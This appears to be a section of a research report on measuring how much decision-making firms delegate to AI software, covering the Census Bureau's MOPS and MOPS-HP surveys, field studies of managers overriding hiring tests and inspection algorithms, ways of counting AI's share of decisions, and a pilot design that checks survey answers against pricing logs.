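Research on how people respond to algorithms gives some reason to expect that managers will approve recommendations without reading them. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that people typically defer to automated tools and that their overrides tend to make decisions worse. It also cites evidence that people unconsciously focus on the factors a tool highlights, so even a manager who reads every recommendation may still let the software guide the decision.

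Yet in some workplaces, people often overrule software. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, with green the most promising. Managers could hire whomever they preferred. The data cover 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began.

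The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better score. They divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible with those applicants. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs. A manager who hires one of each makes four exceptions, because four greens were passed over for a yellow. Hiring two yellows would have passed over all five greens twice, making ten exceptions, so the manager's exception rate is four out of ten, or 40 percent. The average rate in the data was 22 percent.

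The managers clearly had authority over hiring, but they didn't use it well. Workers stayed just over 25 percent longer once a workplace had adopted the test. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average hired people who stayed 6 to 7 percent less time than other managers' hires. When managers chose a red applicant over better-scoring applicants whom the firm hired later, the later hires stayed 12 to 14 percent longer than the red ones. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that workers hired as exceptions made up for their shorter stays by working faster.

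The study has two main weaknesses. First, the researchers couldn't see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases where a green applicant turned the job down. The result still held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where refusals are less likely to explain it. Second, firms didn't assign discretion to managers at random.

A manager whose applicants are all rated green has nothing to overrule, so her low exception rate doesn't mean that she defers to the hiring test. Hoffman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the number of exceptions by the number possible. The draft module's item on interventions collects only the share of decisions that people changed, so a plant with easy cases would wrongly appear to defer to its AI system.

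The restaurant pilot shows how far practice can depart from the official procedure. In early 2016 the city used three rankings of restaurants: one from the inspectors, one based on each restaurant's average number of past violations, and one from a machine-learning model that also used Yelp reviews. The city combined the top restaurants from each ranking into one list in random order and asked the inspectors to work down it.

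| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Share that inspectors visited |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors only | 293 | 58% |
| Average of past violations only | 97 | 29% |
| Machine-learning model only | 108 | 27% |

The restaurants the algorithms chose had over 50 percent more violations than those the inspectors chose. Inspectors said afterwards they had been trying to reduce travel, but Glaeser and colleagues found that the inspectors often drove past a closer restaurant that an algorithm had recommended. The size of the loss is uncertain, because inspectors reached only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists and nobody knows how clean the others were.

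The module's answers about official procedure can be wrong in either direction. Someone at the city who described the procedure on a form would have overstated the algorithms' authority, because inspectors weren't following the list. The same kind of answer understates the system's authority when the manager approves everything unread. It was not unusual for this city to leave the choice to its inspectors. The published version of *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* reports interviews with 55 inspection departments, all of which gave inspectors considerable authority.

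Even an accurate count of overrides can miss a tool's influence. In *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm's risk score. Yet the workers didn't direct their investigations towards children with higher scores, but used other information to make better choices in other respects. An analyst who checked only how often decisions matched the score might have wrongly concluded that the tool made no difference. The tool influenced the workers' decisions while the workers kept the authority to make them, so a survey needs to treat influence and authority separately.

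All three field settings differ from automatic pricing in what happens when someone ignores the system. An inspector who ignores a recommendation doesn't visit the restaurant, and a hiring manager who ignores a score loses nothing by it. In Ohio, a manager who ignores the pricing software leaves its price in place. Overruling the software takes effort, so managers there would probably do it less often than these studies suggest.

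### Ten thousand prices and forty hires

Software tends to take over frequent, small decisions first, which makes the overall percentage of decisions made by AI hard to interpret. Suppose a plant makes 10,000 price changes in a year, and AI decides 9,800 of them. People decide the other 200, along with 40 hires and 5 capital purchases. AI has made 97.6 percent of the decisions, but none about hiring or capital purchases.

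| What counts as one decision | AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each price change, hire or purchase | 9,800 | 10,045 | 97.6% |
| The same, but with each night's automatic price changes counted together | 245 | 490 | 50% |
| Each area, credited to whoever settles most cases in it | 1 | 3 | 33% |

The middle row assumes that the software changed 40 prices a night on 245 nights. The plant is the same in every row.

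The 97.6 percent figure helps with planning oversight. If a person needed two minutes to check each automatic price, checking them all would take about 327 hours a year. If 1 percent of the prices were wrong, the plant would have 98 mistakes to find. But the percentage is a poor way to compare plants, because a plant that sells thousands of products will have a higher one than a plant that sells ten, even if both follow the same rules.

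If software makes 98 percent of a company's price changes but none of its hires or purchases, the company has delegated one area in three to AI. This figure measures how widely the company has delegated decisions, and it suits a survey like the MOPS, which has a fixed list of areas. However, it would be the same if software made only 51 percent of the price changes. Publishing the share of decisions made by software in each area would show the difference, but respondents would have to count their decisions, which is easy with a pricing log and harder without one.

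Neither figure reflects the stakes of each decision. Suppose an automatic price change typically moves revenue by $20 and a manual one by $2,000, while a hire costs $60,000 a year and a capital purchase $300,000. AI would then account for $196,000 out of about $4.5 million, or 4 percent. That total is hard to defend because it adds changes in revenue to wages and equipment costs. Weighting by money works better within a single area such as pricing, where the software makes 98 percent of the changes but accounts for only a third of the resulting change in revenue.

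The choice of measure matters even more for tracking change. If the plant let AI decide all 40 hires the following year, AI's share of all decisions would rise only from 97.6 to 98.0 percent, but the number of areas where AI makes most decisions would double from one to two.

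## Earlier adaptations of the survey and where an AI module could run

The Census Bureau has already adapted the MOPS for hospitals, where it is hard to tell who has authority. Administrators control the budget, but doctors and nurses make most of the decisions about patients. The hospital version, the MOPS-HP, went to about 3,200 hospitals and covered their management in 2019 and 2020. According to the Census Bureau, Harvard Business School helped develop and fund it.

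### From factories to hospitals

The U.S. Census Bureau kept many of the factory questions but changed their vocabulary for hospitals. In *MOPS-HP (Management and Organizational Practices Survey-Hospitals)* (2018), a list of draft questions for testing, the factory form's opening question about production problems became one about problems in delivering care. Enough questions matched for the bureau to publish a "Manufacturing-Comparable Index" alongside the other hospital scores. The bureau also wrote new questions, including some on how clinical teams work together and on protocols, a hospital's standard procedures for treating patients.

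The U.S. Census Bureau at first planned to question several people at each hospital. It drafted 35 questions for clinical managers and 20 for chief financial officers. *Chief Financial Officers Protocol* (2018), the bureau's script for test interviews, includes questions about whether one letter would reach everybody or each person would need a separate login. The final form had 39 questions and went only to the chief nursing officer. Using a single respondent is simpler, but it would suit an AI module less well, since no one person is likely to know all the answers.

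The hospital form brought back a type of question that the bureau had dropped from the factory form after 2010, on who allocates work, and included another on who updates the clinical protocols. Where respondents could tick several staff positions, the bureau sorted the answers into senior managers, middle managers and non-managers. "AI systems" could be a fourth group, but the hospital score counted only the ticked answer that the bureau considered most structured, so it would leave out either the AI system or the person who shared the decision. The 2021 factory survey averaged the ticked answers instead, which would give a manager and an AI system equal credit even if one of them made nearly all the decisions. The draft module avoids both problems by allowing only one answer for each type of decision.

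The bureau's standards require staff to test any new or substantially revised question on respondents, unless time or money is extremely short. Zawacki and Willimack (2020), in *Standards Review of Questions added to MOPS-HP w/o Cognitive Testing*, describe a use of this exception in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the survey's managers wanted to add two questions, on how hospitals moved staff between units and how quickly they updated protocols. Two of the bureau's testing experts reviewed the wording separately and finished in under three weeks. One objected that "one central person" was unclear, and the managers changed it to "one central office". To make room for the new questions, the managers dropped two on medical records.

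An AI module shouldn't rely on expert review alone, because an expert can spot an ambiguous phrase but can't tell from a question's wording whether a plant manager knows how the pricing software works.

The law required hospitals to reply, and AONL's *Failure to complete MOPS hospital survey may bring prosecution, penalties*, a notice from an association of nurse leaders, warned members of penalties of up to $5,000. Even so, the response rate was 67.1 percent for 2020 and 54.9 percent for 2019. The 2020 draft had covered 2014 and 2019, and one of the expert reviewers warned that many respondents would struggle with the earlier year. Shortening the gap to one year evidently didn't solve the problem. Some answers may be missing because the draft excused people from answering for a year before they joined the hospital. An AI module that covers only the latest year would avoid the lower response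 for the earlier year.

### Smaller and foreign versions

Brittany Bond, a doctoral student at MIT, adapted the survey for one large multinational company. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Fresh Uses for the Management and Organizational Practices Survey Instrument* explains that she cut the 16 management questions to 10 that managers in any department could answer about how they ran their own teams. About 500 managers took part, over 75 percent of those she approached. More than 80 percent of them reported using between half and three-quarters of the structured practices, so the score barely distinguished one manager from another.

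Bond also gave the managers a case about an underperforming employee and compared how accurately they evaluated the employee's work. Those who reported more structured practices gave more accurate evaluations. Bond could therefore check the survey answers against something other than the managers' descriptions of themselves, and a test of AI questions could do the same.

A company could use the same approach to measure how much its software decides. Managers could answer for their own departments, and the company could check their answers against its records. The results would describe only that company.

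Britain's Office for National Statistics modelled its Management and Expectations Survey on the MOPS. It covers service firms as well as manufacturers, and its 2023 wave included questions on AI adoption. The US Census Bureau also asked firms outside manufacturing about management in a 2015 survey of entrepreneurs. An AI module could therefore cover firms outside manufacturing too.

### What the MOPS could carry

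The U.S. Census Bureau sent the 2021 MOPS to about 53,500 plants and reports a response rate of 67.6 percent, or about 36,000 plants. The respondents accounted for 69.9 percent of the sample's shipments, so large plants were about as likely to reply as small ones. To make up for missing replies, the bureau gives extra weight to responding plants in the same industry. This weighting wouldn't correct the results if, within an industry, plants that delegate a lot to AI were less willing to fill in the form.

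The bureau expected the 48-question form to take 45 minutes. At that pace, the eight questions in the draft AI module would take 7.5 minutes per plant, or 6,375 hours across the 51,000 plants in the bureau's original plan. That time would be worth about $250,000 at the accountant's wage the bureau used. Both figures would probably be higher in practice, because many respondents would have to ask a colleague about the software. The National Federation of Independent Business, which represents small companies, had already objected to the 2021 survey as unnecessary and burdensome.

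Outside funding matters more than respondents' time. The U.S. Census Bureau estimated that the 2021 wave would cost $1.58 million, of which the University of Chicago's business school and two parts of Stanford University would contribute about $1.43 million, or 90 percent, in money and services. Another wave therefore depends on finding sponsors. A sponsor interested in AI might be easier to find now than in 2021, but the bureau would still have to weigh that sponsor's questions against the ones needed for comparison with earlier waves.

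Coverage is a bigger weakness. AI use is highest in industries such as information services, which the MOPS doesn't cover. It also doesn't fully cover manufacturers. The box company's Chicago office wouldn't receive a form because it is a separate establishment that makes nothing. The bureau would learn about the office's pricing software only if someone in Ohio knew about it. The survey also omits small single-site companies, which might let an off-the-shelf program set all their prices because they can't afford a pricing team. A MOPS module could therefore show how much authority AI has in larger factories, but the result would be a poor guide to the whole economy.

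The results would also arrive late. The 2021 figures describe factories before ChatGPT but came out five months after its release.

### Whether there will be another wave

The U.S. Census Bureau considers a cycle of about five years appropriate because management practices change slowly. On that schedule, the next wave would cover 2026 and go out in 2027. The bureau seems not to have announced it. The survey's home page, *Management and Organizational Practices Survey (MOPS)*, did not mention a new wave when it was last revised in September 2025.

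A new wave would also need a new parent survey. The MOPS took its sample from the Annual Survey of Manufactures, which the bureau has since folded into the Annual Integrated Economic Survey (AIES). The AIES has combined seven annual business surveys since survey year 2023, according to *FRN on the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2026), a notice from the Census Project, a coalition of groups that use census data. The bureau had planned to use the old factory sample only through 2023. A new sample would need to preserve the link to each plant's sales, payroll and investment.

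The bureau could build a sample of factories from the companies in the AIES using the method it used for the hospital survey, the MOPS-HP. That survey covered individual hospitals, but its host, the Service Annual Survey, sampled companies. The bureau therefore included every general hospital that belonged to a sampled company and gave each one a weight. For example, if a region had 50 hospitals of a certain type and sampled companies ran 32 of them, each of the 32 would count as 50 ÷ 32, or about 1.56 hospitals.

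The AIES itself could also carry AI questions. The Census Project's *FRN on Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) quotes the bureau's plan for a "modular and subsampled content strategy", which presumably could let the bureau ask some companies questions that others don't get. But the survey is already long. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Information Collection Request* (2026), 358,750 responses will take about 807,000 hours, an average of two and a quarter hours each.

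The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, has asked the bureau to use the AIES to measure spending on AI. Its *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) proposes a separate figure for AI agents and a pilot to test whether businesses can tell the categories apart. Companies record their spending, so these questions should be easier to answer than questions about authority. They would be a poor substitute, though, because spending on a program doesn't show what it is allowed to decide, and even a cheap one can set all of a company's prices.

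### Comparing the routes

Alternatives to the MOPS include a supplement to the fortnightly BTOS, a set of interviews on the WMS model, and the U.S. Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey. *OMB Supporting Stmt Part A*, the bureau's justification for the 2025 Annual Business Survey, describes a mandatory survey of about 222,000 businesses in almost every industry outside farming, with room for new topics each year.

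| Route | Who would answer | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next MOPS | One person for each of about 50,000 factories | Compares AI's authority with the plant manager's | No wave announced; no service firms |
| BTOS supplement | One person for each business | Quick, repeatable and open to nearly all industries | Voluntary, with room for only a few questions |
| Annual Business Survey | One person for each business | Mandatory, with new topics each year | The bureau has just shortened it |
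| Interviews on the WMS model | A plant manager, by telephone | Interviewers can ask what an answer means | Too few plants to measure rare practices |

The Annual Business Survey looks the most promising of these in principle. It would also count a company with 40 plants and one pricing program once instead of 40 times. But in 2025 the bureau removed its questions on management practices, among others, and cut the average time to complete it from 105 minutes to 30. The AI module would make the shortened survey a quarter longer. At the time, the bureau planned to restore the management questions in 2026, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Survey Operations Plan for the Annual Business Survey (ABS) Reference Year 2025* (2026), a draft from January, lists management practices only as a possible future topic.

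Interviews would give the best information about any one plant. In the World Management Survey's *Management in Healthcare Survey Instrument* (2009), interviewers ask hospital managers to describe a recent change and say who usually drives such changes. An interviewer could likewise ask the Ohio manager about the last time she disagreed with the software's price. If she can't remember one, the interviewer could find out whether she agrees with the prices or never looks at them.

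A small interview survey would measure rare practices imprecisely. If 2 percent of plants let software set prices without anyone checking each one, a survey the size of the 2021 MOPS would include about 720 of them. A survey of 500 plants would include about ten, and with that sampling error the true share could be anywhere from roughly 1 to 3.6 percent. At the average pace in the 2006 WMS, six interviewers could complete 500 interviews, but matching the MOPS in the same time would take more than 400 interviewers.

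Interviews are therefore the right way to develop the questions, and the BTOS is the best place to start counting companies that delegate decisions to software. A supplement could include three of the draft items: rejecting job applicants, setting prices, and the largest purchase that software may make alone. Companies plausibly delegate these decisions, and repeating the items every year would show whether the practice was spreading. The full module could wait for a new MOPS, where analysts could compare it with the answers on plants and headquarters.

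### A pilot

A pilot should begin with cognitive interviews at plants that use AI. At the 2021 rate of adoption, 18 plants chosen at random would probably include only four with any AI, and perhaps none that let it decide anything. The researchers would have to look for such plants, for example through companies that sell pricing and purchasing software.

The script for hospital finance chiefs is a good model for testing the AI module. Testers checked how the chiefs understood each question, and also asked whom they would need to consult and who set the hospital's financial targets. Testers of the AI module could ask a manager to describe the last price change from start to finish before she sees the answer options. If she then chooses an option that doesn't fit her description, the wording is probably the problem.

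Everyone in the pilot should also classify the same few invented plants, similar to Bond's exercise. In one, a manager might approve prices proposed by software, 200 at a time. If half the respondents classify this as approval by a person and half as a decision by software, they understand the question differently, since they are all classifying the same plant.

For each plant, the plant manager and whoever looks after the software would then complete the module separately, even if the latter works at headquarters. The letters would have to explain why both were receiving a form. Buffington and colleagues report that just over 800 plants in the 2015 sample shared a name and address with another in the mailing file, and that some people who received two packages sent back only one response.

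Simple agreement between the two would look better than it was, because most pairs would agree that AI decides nothing. Suppose 200 plants gave these answers about prices:

| | Software contact reports that AI decides | Software contact reports that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Manager reports that AI decides | 12 | 8 |
| Manager reports that it doesn't | 8 | 172 |

The pairs agree at 184 plants, or 92 percent. But two people who each answered "AI decides" at random 10 percent of the time would agree at 82 percent of plants. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

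κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. At 28 plants, at least one of the two people reported that AI decides prices, but both did at only 12. If the real results looked like this, the bureau could still publish a rough national share, but researchers shouldn't classify a plant from one person's answer.

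Two people can also agree and both be wrong, so the last step would be to compare their answers with the software's logs. A pricing log should show when each price took effect and whether anyone approved it first. From this, researchers could work out two error rates: the share of plants with delegated pricing that report it (*h*), and the share of other plants that report it by mistake (*f*). They could then correct the survey's figure:

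true share = (reported share − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

If 6.85 percent of plants reported delegated pricing, with *h* at 80 percent and *f* at 3 percent, the true share would be 5 percent. When delegation is rare, a small error in *f* changes this estimate a lot. If *f* were 5 percent, the true share would be only about 2.5 percent. Measuring a 3 percent error rate to within one percentage point would take logs from about 1,100 plants without delegated pricing, which is far too many for a pilot. The plants that agreed to share their logs might also keep better records than the rest.

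A cheaper method would be to run the survey first and then check the logs of a random 200 of the plants that reported delegated pricing. With the original error rates, the check would confirm about 117 of them, or 58 percent. Since 6.85 percent of plants reported delegated pricing, and 58 percent of that is about 4 percent, the bureau could report that at least 4 percent of plants had delegated their pricing to AI. At another 1 percent of plants, software would have set the prices but the respondent didn't report it.
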